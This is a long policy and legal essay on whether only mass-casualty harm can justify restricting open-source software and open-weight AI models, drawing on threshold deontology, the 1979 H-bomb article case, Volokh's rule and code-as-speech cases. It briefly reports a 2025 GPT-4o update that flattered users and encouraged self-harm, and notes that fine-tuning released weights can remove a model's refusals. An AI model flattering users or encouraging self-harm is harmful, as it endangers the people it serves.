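# Mass-casualty severity as the threshold for restricting open-source software and open AI models

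## The argument that only mass-casualty harm can outweigh openness

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have extended part of this practice to their models by publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. Policymakers have argued since at least 2023 about whether developers should remain free to do this with the most capable models. Those who favour limits have often warned that a freely available model could help someone start a pandemic.

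Some defenders of openness hold that only a mass-casualty catastrophe could justify a restriction. They value open software, open science and free expression highly enough to tolerate fraud, hacking and even some deaths to keep them. They propose that governments consider restriction only if the worst plausible harm exceeds a set severity threshold. Proposed thresholds range from dozens of deaths in one event to tens of thousands. A related historical claim is that advocates of restriction turned to biology because their audience had a high threshold and few other dangers would meet it.

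### What openness protects

The practical case for open development is about cost and access. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts. Published weights let a university or small company start from a finished model, adapt it to a minority language or medical notes, and run it on its own machines without sending data elsewhere. Outsiders can also look for flaws. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. They also list the decentralisation of power as a benefit.

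Open scientific publication lets other researchers check a result and build on it. Even people who want to withhold some biological data start from openness as the norm. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a framework that would keep most such data open and restrict only the narrow portion that would make misuse markedly easier.

Free expression rests on people's interest in telling others what they think and on others' interest in hearing it. According to Howard's *Freedom of Speech*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these interests make coercive limits difficult to justify. The listener's interest matters a good deal for software, since the person who loses most from a ban on publication may be a user the developer will never meet.

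### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Open development, open publication and free expression carry a strong presumption in their favour. Anyone who wants to restrict them has to supply the reason.
2. Nobody can recall software after publication. A restriction that aims to prevent harm must therefore come before release, when the harm is still a forecast.
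3. Ordinary misuse, meaning crime and damage of a size that societies already live with, is a price worth paying for openness.
4. So only a harm far outside the ordinary range can justify restriction.
5. Among the harms people could do with published information, a contagious pathogen fits that description best, because it spreads by itself and a single actor can start it.

Few participants in the debate reject the presumption in favor of openness. The premise that a release cannot be recalled can support either side. A defender of openness can say that a restriction before release burdens every harmless user because of a harm that is only predicted. An opponent can answer that a regulator can reverse a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release.

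Most of the disagreement is about ordinary misuse. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn defends tolerating it in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), arguing that even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people, could be worth it if open models sped up cures for several cancers. That would be 500 deaths, weighed against a benefit that the post only supposes. Other kinds of ordinary misuse look less tolerable. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This harm does not kill many people in one event, so anyone who thinks it could justify some restriction rejects the claim that only mass-casualty harm can outweigh openness.

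Legislators have not always accepted the premise either. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to outlaw the publication of bomb recipes on the internet, and Congress later prohibited sharing them in narrow circumstances. Home-made bombs had by then killed hundreds of people, far fewer than a pandemic could. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, recounts the episode and adds that the law seems to have had little effect, which a defender of openness might well count in favour of the threshold.

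Contagion does distinguish biological weapons from other weapons. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. It killed 13 people and injured over 5,000, but the harm did not spread beyond those exposed to the gas. Biological agents reproduce, so a small release can grow into a worldwide calamity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat this as the feature that separates them from every other weapon of mass destruction. Whether a single actor could release a biological agent is more doubtful. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Matsakis that each stage of the work requires different specialists with hands-on laboratory knowledge. Her objection concerns the likelihood of an attack, not the size of the worst case, which comes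 first under a severity threshold.

### What "restriction" can mean

The word covers measures that differ greatly in severity. A government can forbid publication outright or require a licence beforehand, and US lawyers call either one a prior restraint. Export controls limit who abroad may receive a technology, so they come close to banning publication on the open internet. Liability leaves developers free to publish but makes them pay for any damage afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear power plants operate under a strict form of liability. A developer may also voluntarily withhold a model, or release it to progressively larger groups and watch for problems.

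*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of public access, set by a risk assessment, in place of a choice between open and closed. Such proposals make a single threshold look too coarse. A company that keeps its own weights private violates nobody's freedom of expression and hardly needs a risk of mass casualties to justify its decision. The mass-casualty threshold makes most sense as a limit on bans and licences.

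### Thresholds, expected harm and absolute rights

An absolute right to publish would rule out restriction whatever the consequences. Few people in this debate defend one. The more serious rival to a severity threshold is expected harm, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and summed over outcomes:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Weighing expected harm and applying a severity threshold can rank the same cases in opposite order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing one model would almost certainly lead to 300 deaths in scattered crimes over ten years, while publishing another would add a one-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected tolls are 300 and 100, so a regulator who weighs expected harm worries more about the first model. Under a threshold of 10,000 deaths in one event, the regulator can consider restricting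 only the second. If the chance of the epidemic rises to one in 1,000, its expected toll becomes 1,000 and both methods rank the second model as the greater concern.

A mass-casualty threshold prevents officials from justifying censorship by adding up many small or speculative harms, and it doesn't require a precise probability for an event that has never happened. But neglecting probability is also its main defect. Almost any technology has some imaginable use that ends in mass death, so remote scenarios can be excluded only by judging whether they are "plausible", a less precise test than the probability estimates in an expected-harm calculation. Advocates of a restriction therefore have more reason to describe the worst case vividly than to establish how probable it is.

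Meeting the mass-casualty threshold should not be enough to justify a restriction, because the benefits of openness still count. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates expected deaths and weighs them against the help that open models give to safety research, which might lower the risk of an even larger disaster.

### Threshold deontology

Moral philosophers have developed a rule with the same structure. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. A threshold deontologist accepts such a prohibition until the consequences of obeying it become dire enough, and then reasons as a consequentialist, judging the act by its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007, revised 2024) gives the example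 that one may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between those numbers. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, attributes the position to the legal philosopher Michael Moore and notes that past the threshold the forbidden act may even become a duty.

The standard objection is that any particular number seems arbitrary. Why should the threshold for torture be a thousand lives and not nine hundred, or two thousand? Thresholds also give odd results just below the line. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it seems permissible to put one more person in danger, since the total would then justify the act that saves everyone. Alexander suspects that thresholds are an ad hoc way to escape counterexamples that would otherwise defeat the theory. Moore replies, in *The Rationality of Threshold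 Deontology* (2018), that whether this is so depends on a more basic question about how to understand deontology.

Lawmakers can accept a more arbitrary threshold than philosophers can. A speed limit could be a few miles an hour higher or lower, and drivers would still be better off with one. This answers the objection about precision, but it does not settle whether the threshold for restricting software should be near fifty deaths or near fifty thousand.

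The details of the theory are awkward for defenders of openness. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the sliding-scale version, the threshold varies with the gravity of the wrong, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Delaying the publication of a file is a much smaller wrong than torture, so a harm much smaller than a pandemic might justify it. The encyclopedia also mentions thresholds on permissions, under which a person's freedom to do as she likes gives way when the results are awful enough. A developer's freedom to publish is more like such a permission than like an innocent person's right not to be tortured. These points don't refute a mass-casualty bar, but they do mean that its defenders need a separate argument that restricting openness is itself a very grave wrong.

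### Open weights, irreversibility and marginal risk

An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with Llama. But the weights are what matter for misuse, because anyone who has them can run the model privately and change it.

Bengio and colleagues describe how publishing a model's weights shifts control from the developer to users. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, filter outputs, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, users can switch off any external filter and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) until it no longer refuses requests. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual abusers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere.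 *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a forum discussion, treats open-weight release as a special case because it removes many of the measures that a government or company might use later.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which the company could not withdraw in the same way. Developers of open models therefore have to build in protections before release. One promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that this protects against malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may lose some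 useful abilities.

The harm from a release depends on more than whether it can be undone, so analysts use marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. *Propaganda or Science* divides this into two tests. The first is whether people can easily find the same information elsewhere. If they can, the model adds little. There is no point in stopping a model from explaining gunpowder when an encyclopedia does so. The second is whether missing information is what holds attackers back. Governments control refined uranium rather than physics textbooks because the uranium is scarce and knowledge of atomic physics is widespread. If knowledge made up 0.1 per cent of the difficulty of building a biological weapon, a model could remove at most that 0.1 per cent.

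These are sensible demands, but a rule that looks at one release at a time can miss the cumulative risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each looks acceptable. If each of ten releases raised the yearly chance of a disaster by 5 per cent over the level its predecessor left, no single one would seem alarming, but the chance would end up 63 per cent higher. The rule would miss this increase because it compares each release with "existing models", which include the earlier releases. This baseline also moves quickly, as the same report puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

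A severity threshold does not help solve this. The worst case may be a pandemic for all ten models, so all ten meet the threshold, and the hard question is still how much each one adds to the risk.

### Two explanations for the prominence of biology

Matsakis found that by November 2023 people had repeatedly cited biological weapons as a reason for caution about open-source AI. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, had just warned of AI-made bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. A forum post, *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk, right?*, described hearing the example from more and more prominent voices and reported finding no analysis of how large a share of AI risk it represented. Commenters disagreed about the share.

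One personal account shows how the pandemic example can persuade someone who cares about openness. In *Public Weights?*, the blogger jefftk (2023) regarded a world in which people could reach language models only through a few heavily regulated organisations as "a massive loss of potential", but saw no way to avoid both that outcome and widespread destruction unless someone invents safeguards that users cannot remove. In 2017 jefftk had asked for examples of risk from AI and liked none of them very much, but by 2023 found it quite plausible that a model could talk someone through creating a pandemic. This fits the historical claim but is weak evidence for it, because jefftk had coworkers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and would have had pandemics in mind however severe a harm had to be to outweigh openness.

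The focus on biology may be sound priority-setting, because starting a pandemic is the worst thing that a released model is reasonably likely to help people do. If so, people who focus on biology should also worry about it where openness is not at stake, such as in closed models or the sale of synthetic DNA. They should have compared it with cyberattacks and chemical weapons before settling on it. Their concern should also follow the evidence on uplift (the measured improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task with a model's help) and fall when controlled studies find little. One early sign supports this explanation. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons, and the safeguards were a condition of releasing products, not of keeping them closed.

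The other explanation is that advocates already wanted to limit open models and needed a catastrophe to persuade people unmoved by smaller harms. If so, one would expect them to raise biology mostly in disputes over openness, and to make confident claims before experiments supported them. One would also expect them to leave better-documented harms, such as fraud and abuse imagery, out of the case for restriction because those harms kill too few people. If the biological evidence weakened, they would be expected to cite some other catastrophe and recommend the same policy.

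Both explanations could be true, since a danger can rank first and also be the only one that meets the threshold. So biology's prominence alone cannot distinguish between them. It is more informative to look at when people began to worry about biology and how they treated dangers below the threshold.

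## The hydrogen-bomb article and an exception for extraordinary harm

Long before AI models could be downloaded, American courts weighed publication against mass death in a case about the hydrogen bomb. Early in 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print an article by a freelance writer, Howard Morland, called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The editor, Erwin Knoll, gave some of his reasons that June in remarks now archived by MPR (1979), a public radio network. He recalled that the magazine had published a complaint as early as 1953 that secrecy about nuclear weapons stifled public debate on nuclear policy. Knoll also wanted to show that the secrecy did not work.

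The managing editor sent a draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that the draft contained "restricted data". Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, that term covers all data on the design of nuclear weapons that the government has not declassified, whoever produced them, including what a reporter works out by reading public sources and asking questions. The officials offered to rewrite the restricted passages. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, Knoll told them he found it hard to believe that a writer with so little background had uncovered perhaps the country's most important secret. The magazine refused the rewrite and the government sued. A federal judge temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

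### What the Pentagon Papers case required

The government was asking for a prior restraint. The leading case on prior restraints was *New York Times Co. v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court had decided eight years earlier, in 1971. The Nixon administration had tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam, and lost. A short unsigned opinion held that any prior restraint faces a heavy presumption that it is unconstitutional, and that the government had not overcome it.

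The justices gave their reasons separately. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment left no room for orders blocking publication. William Brennan would allow one only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea, and he objected to the government's claims about what "could" or "might" happen. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that information that would set off a nuclear holocaust might qualify even in peacetime. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, asked whether disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Brennan and Stewart both required grave harm and near certainty that it would follow.

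White added that the newspapers might still face prosecution once they had published. By the time of a prosecution, the public has read the text and a jury can consider its effects, whereas an injunction keeps the text sealed, so readers cannot tell whether the danger was real. White complained that a ruling about sealed documents would give later courts little guidance.

### The judge's "disparity of risk"

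In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) accepted that Morland's article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and a team of talented scientists. But only five countries had the weapon, and he thought the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation build one sooner by avoiding dead ends. The government also had a statute that authorised an injunction, which it had lacked in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case.

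Judge Warren decided the case by comparing two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights, but people can repeal a bad law or overturn a bad judgment. If he wrongly let it publish, the result could be "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would also make the right to publish meaningless. Warren called this a disparity of risk. He put little weight on the article's value because he could find no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

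This comparison sets the worst imaginable result of one mistake against the ordinary result of the other, without considering how likely either is. It would treat a text with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to nuclear war the same way. Warren did make findings about likelihood elsewhere, mainly that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in print. He also found that publication would do direct and immediate damage, as Stewart's test required, but the damage he named was that foreign weapons programmes would speed up. Any explosion was presumably years away and depended on a foreign government's decisions, which is hard to reconcile with Brennan's example of a ship already at sea.

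The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged both sides to settle. It warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The judge liked the idea of a settlement and offered a panel of mediators. The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reported that the magazine's lawyer refused because the editors would not bargain over press freedom.

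The government dropped the case that September, after another Madison publication printed a letter describing much of the same design. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* describes the magazine as resisting the government's attempt to end the case without a ruling. The appeals court dismissed the appeal, the article appeared in November, and no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, notes that the opinion still serves as a precedent in disputes over classified information.

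Experts disagreed about whether the article was dangerous. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript. The magazine's experts, whose statement appears in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, thought that many competent scientists might well work them out from public documents and ordinary physics. They located the basic secret in eleven lines of the manuscript. Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), also doubts that the article seriously threatened national security, because only advanced countries have the industry to build a hydrogen bomb, and those countries probably have scientists who could deduce how it works. This is an early form of the marginal-risk argument, and the judge's remarks about heavy industry support it. If this argument is right, the best-known American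 order against publication on grounds of mass death stopped an article that added little to the danger.

### Volokh's rule

Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, nevertheless wants courts to be able to stop a text that really is as dangerous as the judge feared. His article is the clearest legal statement of a severity threshold. It deals with crime-facilitating speech, meaning speech that gives some listeners information they can use to commit crimes, whatever the speaker intends. A chemistry textbook that describes explosives is an example, and so is a newspaper report that names a witness. Most such speech is dual-use, since honest people have good reasons to want it. Volokh would let the government restrict speech that substantially facilitates crime in three situations:

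1. The speaker addresses a few people and knows that they are likely to use the information to commit a crime or escape punishment.
2. The information has virtually no lawful use, even if the speaker publishes it widely. Computer passwords and social security numbers are his examples.
3. The information facilitates extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

He is confident about speech to known criminals and tentative about the other two.

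Speech outside the exception stays protected, even when it leads to deaths. The United States had over 17,000 homicides a year when Volokh wrote, and he accepts a few more as a consequence of the First Amendment. He sets the threshold for extraordinary harm at a risk of tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. He argues that free-speech rules developed around ordinary dangers and may not suit dangers orders of magnitude greater. Under the exception, the government might forbid publication even by private scientists who had never signed a secrecy agreement, and in effect only people with official permission could do research in these fields.

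The rule does not distinguish slight harms from serious ones that fall short of its exception for extraordinary harm. The argument for protecting dangerous speech refers to a slightly higher risk of homicide, but the rule as written would also protect a widely published dual-use text that led to 5,000 scattered murders a year.

Volokh sets the threshold this high partly because he doubts that judges could hold a lower one. The obvious legal tests would extend the exception to almost everything, since even a newspaper article that gives the address of a site with pirated files may facilitate a felony. If courts upheld a ban on bomb recipes, legislators could argue that drugs are just as deadly, and later that hacking costs billions of dollars. Judges tend to defer to legislators about how serious a crime is, so the exception would gradually expand. A single incident that kills tens of thousands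 of people is far enough from everyday crime that people would recognise each case as an exception.

The same worry explains why Volokh wants the test to mention severity openly. A judge determined to stop a smallpox recipe could instead declare that instructions are conduct and not speech, or that scientific speech deserves less protection than political speech, but either theory would also justify suppressing a chemistry textbook. A test of the speaker's purpose would restrict too little, because *The Progressive* did not want anyone to build a bomb and so would have escaped it. Judges might then treat knowledge of the danger as a kind of intent, which would expose every publisher who realises that a criminal might read the work to restrictions. Volokh expects judges to allow some restrictions of this sort whatever scholars think, and he wants to give them a reason that applies to little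 else.

Volokh concedes that secret research into countermeasures may be much less effective than open research, so a ban could hold back people working on vaccines or on detectors for smuggled bombs more than it holds back attackers. It would also damage public debate. Voters may need technical detail, for instance to decide whether shops should sell a certain laboratory device, although the judge in 1979 supposed otherwise. One of Volokh's examples, a 2001 paper on a vaccine-resistant mousepox virus, alerted governments to a threat and also made it worse. Officials might also stretch the exception to cover, say, discussion of security gaps at nuclear power plants. Volokh thinks a narrow exception is still worth these risks. He does not estimate the loss to defensive research, though, and if that loss is large, a restriction could increase the deaths it is supposed to prevent.

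### Leaving out probability

Volokh considers an expected-harm test in footnote 428 but sets it aside because he thinks the probability of harm is too hard to estimate for the test to be practical in court. He would tentatively let the government ban explanations of how to build nuclear or biological weapons without asking judges to guess how likely anyone is to use them.

The rest of the rule still keeps out some scenarios that are merely vivid. Roughly speaking, the harm that a text adds in a year is

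added expected deaths = a × s × d

where a is the number of serious attempts at an attack per year, s is the increase in the chance of success that the text brings, and d is the number of deaths if an attack succeeds. The threshold sets d at tens of thousands. The requirement that speech "substantially" facilitate crime deals with s, since Volokh accepts that obvious or very general information gives criminals little help, and that one more copy of a widely available text gives them hardly any. A thriller about a villain with a plague would fail on s. Only a drops out altogether.

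That omission can still change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text raises an attack's chance of success by one percentage point and that a successful attack kills 50,000 people. If there is a serious attempt every ten years, the text adds 50 expected deaths a year. If there is one every thousand years, it adds half an expected death a year. The rule treats the two cases alike. Yet a court could learn something useful about the attempt rate, *a*, without settling on a figure. For example, it could learn how many groups have ever tried to obtain the weapon.

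The bigger weakness in practice may be the requirement that the text give substantial assistance. In 1979 the judge had to decide how much one article would help a foreign weapons programme, with eminent scientists on both sides, and the size of the possible catastrophe helped to settle the matter in the government's favour. In Volokh's later view, the judge probably overestimated the help. A threshold based on severity puts most pressure on the finding that should protect harmless texts from restriction, because a judge who has just read about tens of thousands of deaths will be reluctant to call the assistance insubstantial.

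Bringing probability back would not guarantee better decisions. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951) the Supreme Court upheld convictions for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government, even though the leading opinion used something close to an expected-harm test, weighing the gravity of the evil discounted by its improbability. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) later gave advocacy much stronger protection, allowing a state to punish it only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Volokh sees little reason to require imminence for instructions, because a bomb recipe is as useful to a planner months before an attack as on the day before. But he would not extend his exception to people who merely advocate mass murder, because he doubts that such advocacy does much to influence whether terrorists build these weapons.

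### The law on bomb-making instructions

Congress has restricted some instruction at a far lower level of harm. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted the recipe for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Witnesses soon told a Senate panel that the First Amendment protected most such material and that controlling it on computer networks was nearly impossible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution*.

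The first draft of Senator Feinstein's ban covered anyone with reason to know that the information could be used to make a bomb, which would include many chemistry teachers, according to RCFP's *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995). Joe Biden, then a senator, later recalled that he and two colleagues feared the language might violate the First Amendment and narrowed it, according to a copy of his remarks on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1996). The version the Senate passed in June 1995 applied only to people who intended or knew that the information would be used in a crime.

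Negotiators from the two chambers removed the ban from three successive bills. In the 1997 debate, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Feinstein cited 15 juveniles killed and 366 injured while making explosive devices between 1992 and 1995. Those numbers are far below a mass-casualty threshold, and she argued instead that instructions for a phone bomb or a baby-food bomb have no lawful use. Volokh rejects a similar claim about *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers; he thinks most of its readers are merely curious.

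A study that Congress had requested strongly influenced the law that eventually passed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) distinguished advocacy and general publication from passing on information as part of a crime. The department concluded that the government could punish speakers who did the latter with little constitutional difficulty. Feinstein revived the ban in 1999 after the high school massacre in Littleton, Colorado, and Congress passed it that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Bill Takes Aim at Bomb Instructions on Net* connected the massacre with online bomb information.

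The statute, section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, prohibits teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits giving such information to someone while knowing that they intend to use it for such a crime. Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison. The definition of weapons of mass destruction includes biological weapons, but the statute sets no minimum number of deaths. The Congressional Research Service explains that a crime of violence can be one against property, so teaching someone to firebomb an empty building could violate the statute.

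Christopher Arthur sold manuals and training through a company called Tackleberry Solutions. In 2020 the FBI searched the home of one of his customers and found 14 live pipe bombs identical to those in the manuals. It then sent an informant, who told Arthur that federal firearms agents had visited the informant's house and would probably return. Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to use explosives against them. He received 25 years in prison, including a 20-year term for the teaching. On appeal he argued that the provision on a recipient's known intent would prohibit too much lawful speech by other people, but he did not claim that the First Amendment protected his own lesson.

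The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument by two votes to one in December 2025. In *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, Judge Agee (2025) treated such teaching as speech integral to criminal conduct, much like aiding and abetting, because the student would otherwise lack the means to commit the crime. Aiding and abetting normally requires the helper to share the criminal's purpose, but the majority thought knowing the student's purpose was close enough.

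Judge Roger Gregory dissented, noting that courts have counted gasoline as an explosive and that a professor who had received a threatening letter from a listener might cancel a lecture on combustion for fear of prosecution. He also cited the Justice Department's finding that anyone could easily obtain bomb-making instructions, which undercuts the majority's claim that the student could not have managed without the teacher. But Arthur had planned the defences of a particular house against particular agents, which a library book would not do, and the professor knows far less about any listener's intentions than Arthur knew about his student's. The majority seems right about a case like Arthur's but too quick to assume that instruction is always indispensable.

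The same court treated encouragement without practical help differently in January 2026, when it vacated the convictions of a religious lecturer who, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had urged followers to join fighters abroad. His words had given no operational assistance with any particular crime. Wynn (2026) wrote in the opinion that the government may imprison people for speech only within narrow, well-defined categories.

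The claim that only mass-casualty harm can justify restricting speech is therefore false as a description of American law. The law can restrict a private lesson in making pipe bombs if the teacher knows the student plans a crime, and Volokh's rule would allow that too. Good-faith publication to the general public is much harder to restrict. Agee gives the example of an author who sends a bomb-making book to ten people and learns only afterwards that one of them plans an attack. The author has not broken the provision against teaching someone known to be planning a crime, which seems to cover teaching directed at specific people. The provision on the speaker's own intent fits general publication better, and a website operator pleaded guilty under it in 2002. But people who repost a banned text to protest against censorship do not intend a crime, so their copies can stay online.

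Open-source developers are usually in the same position as the good-faith author. They publish to everyone, know nothing about most of their users and wish nobody harm. If model weights count as speech, which is a separate question, a restriction on such a developer can hardly rest on intent or knowledge. Under Volokh's rule, that leaves extraordinary harm as almost the only ground. Advocates of restriction would therefore have reason to talk about nuclear and biological weapons even if they thought other dangers just as serious. But the biological example is much older than the dispute over open models. Scientists raised recombinant DNA in the hydrogen-bomb case, and Volokh wrote about a terrorist smallpox plague in 2005.

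## Source code, printable guns and whether model weights are speech

Unlike a printed article about the hydrogen bomb, which can help a weapons programme only through people who read it, a program can run on a computer without anyone having read it. American judges have disagreed since the 1990s about how far free-speech law protects something that is both a text and a working tool. Courts have upheld restrictions on code whose worst likely effects were pirated films and bad investment advice, which contradicts the claim that only mass-casualty harm has ever justified restricting software.

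### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Whether a restriction on speech is constitutional depends largely on which of two tests a court applies. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling government interest and the narrowest means of serving it, while intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the restriction. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny when a law singles out speech for its content, and intermediate scrutiny when the law applies regardless of content or targets conduct. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting dangerous models, illustrate the difference with public service announcements. A law against showing cannabis in them depends on content, while a law against televising any of them after 10 p.m. does not.

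Neither test sets a minimum number of deaths. Mark and Scher list highway safety and energy conservation among the interests that the Supreme Court has accepted as important, but the government lost both of the cases behind those examples. Oklahoma had let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, which did little for road safety. New York had banned an electricity company's promotional advertising, including advertising for efficient appliances. The Court agreed that the aims were important but struck down the rules because they fitted those aims badly. Under intermediate scrutiny, then, a government rarely has trouble showing that the harm is big enough, but it must also show that the restriction is suited to the harm.

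### Encryption software

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules listed encryption software among munitions because officials feared foreign targets would use it to hide messages from American intelligence agencies. Bernstein needed a licence to publish, and the State Department refused to license either the program or the academic paper describing it.

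Bernstein sued and won. The trial court held that the paper and the code were both speech (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed on narrower grounds. It ruled only on source code, the text that programmers write, and reasoned that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It did not rule on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The judges also found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection against delay. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein publish.

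A year later the Sixth Circuit decided *Junger v. Daley*, in which a professor wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, chose intermediate scrutiny because code also makes computers do things, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

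Neither case shows that the harm from encryption was too small to justify control. The Ninth Circuit objected mainly to how officials granted licences, and the Sixth Circuit never weighed the harm. Rozenshtein thinks *Bernstein* established only that a text can be speech even though it is code, but many programmers remember it as having established that "code is speech".

### DVD-decryption code

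In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the harm was film piracy. Eric Corley had posted the source and object code of a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios obtained a court order against him under a federal copyright statute that forbids trafficking in such tools.

The Second Circuit held that the protection of code depends on its audience. A programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, while what a program communicates to an ordinary user may be. Communication between programmers is presumptively protected, whether it is in source or object code. Corley's program therefore had some protection, but the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the restriction. The statute applied to the program because the program could instruct a computer to decrypt a disc, and the judges did not regard that capability as speech.

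A federal court kept a program off a website even though no one's life was at stake, which makes the case the clearest counterexample to the claim that only mass death has justified restricting software. Mark and Scher cite three later challenges to the same copyright statute, all of which failed, the last in 2022. In 2000 the Second Circuit had also upheld a rule requiring sellers of trading-advice software to register with a financial regulator, and it declined to treat the software as speech.

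### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. Its best-known design, the Liberator, is a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number, so the police cannot trace it. The federal government first used export controls to keep the files off the internet. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend those controls during the company's lawsuit, partly because any files posted in the meantime would stay online even if the government later won. Judge Warren had compared irreversible and reversible mistakes in much the same way in the hydrogen-bomb case, which involved a far more destructive weapon than a single-shot pistol.

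According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, after the company had settled with the federal government. The state legislature then made it a crime to give code that may be used to print a gun, or part of one, to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

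The Third Circuit rejected that argument in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code, but that courts cannot assume it does, because code is inherently functional. Whoever invokes the amendment must show that the particular use of the code is expressive. In its complaint, the company had lumped together many kinds of file, from machine-ready designs to plain-text notes on assembling guns, and had said too little about what anyone expressed with them. The company had declined the trial judge's invitation to supply the missing facts, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

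Everytown Law (2026), which litigates for gun control, presents the dismissal as confirmation that the Constitution allows laws like New Jersey's. In the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), a co-plaintiff complains that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. The objection has merit, since the judges never tested the law under either level of scrutiny, and a better complaint might have forced them to. That makes the case weaker evidence than *Corley*. Even so, the law remains in force, and the harm it targets resembles ordinary gun crime.

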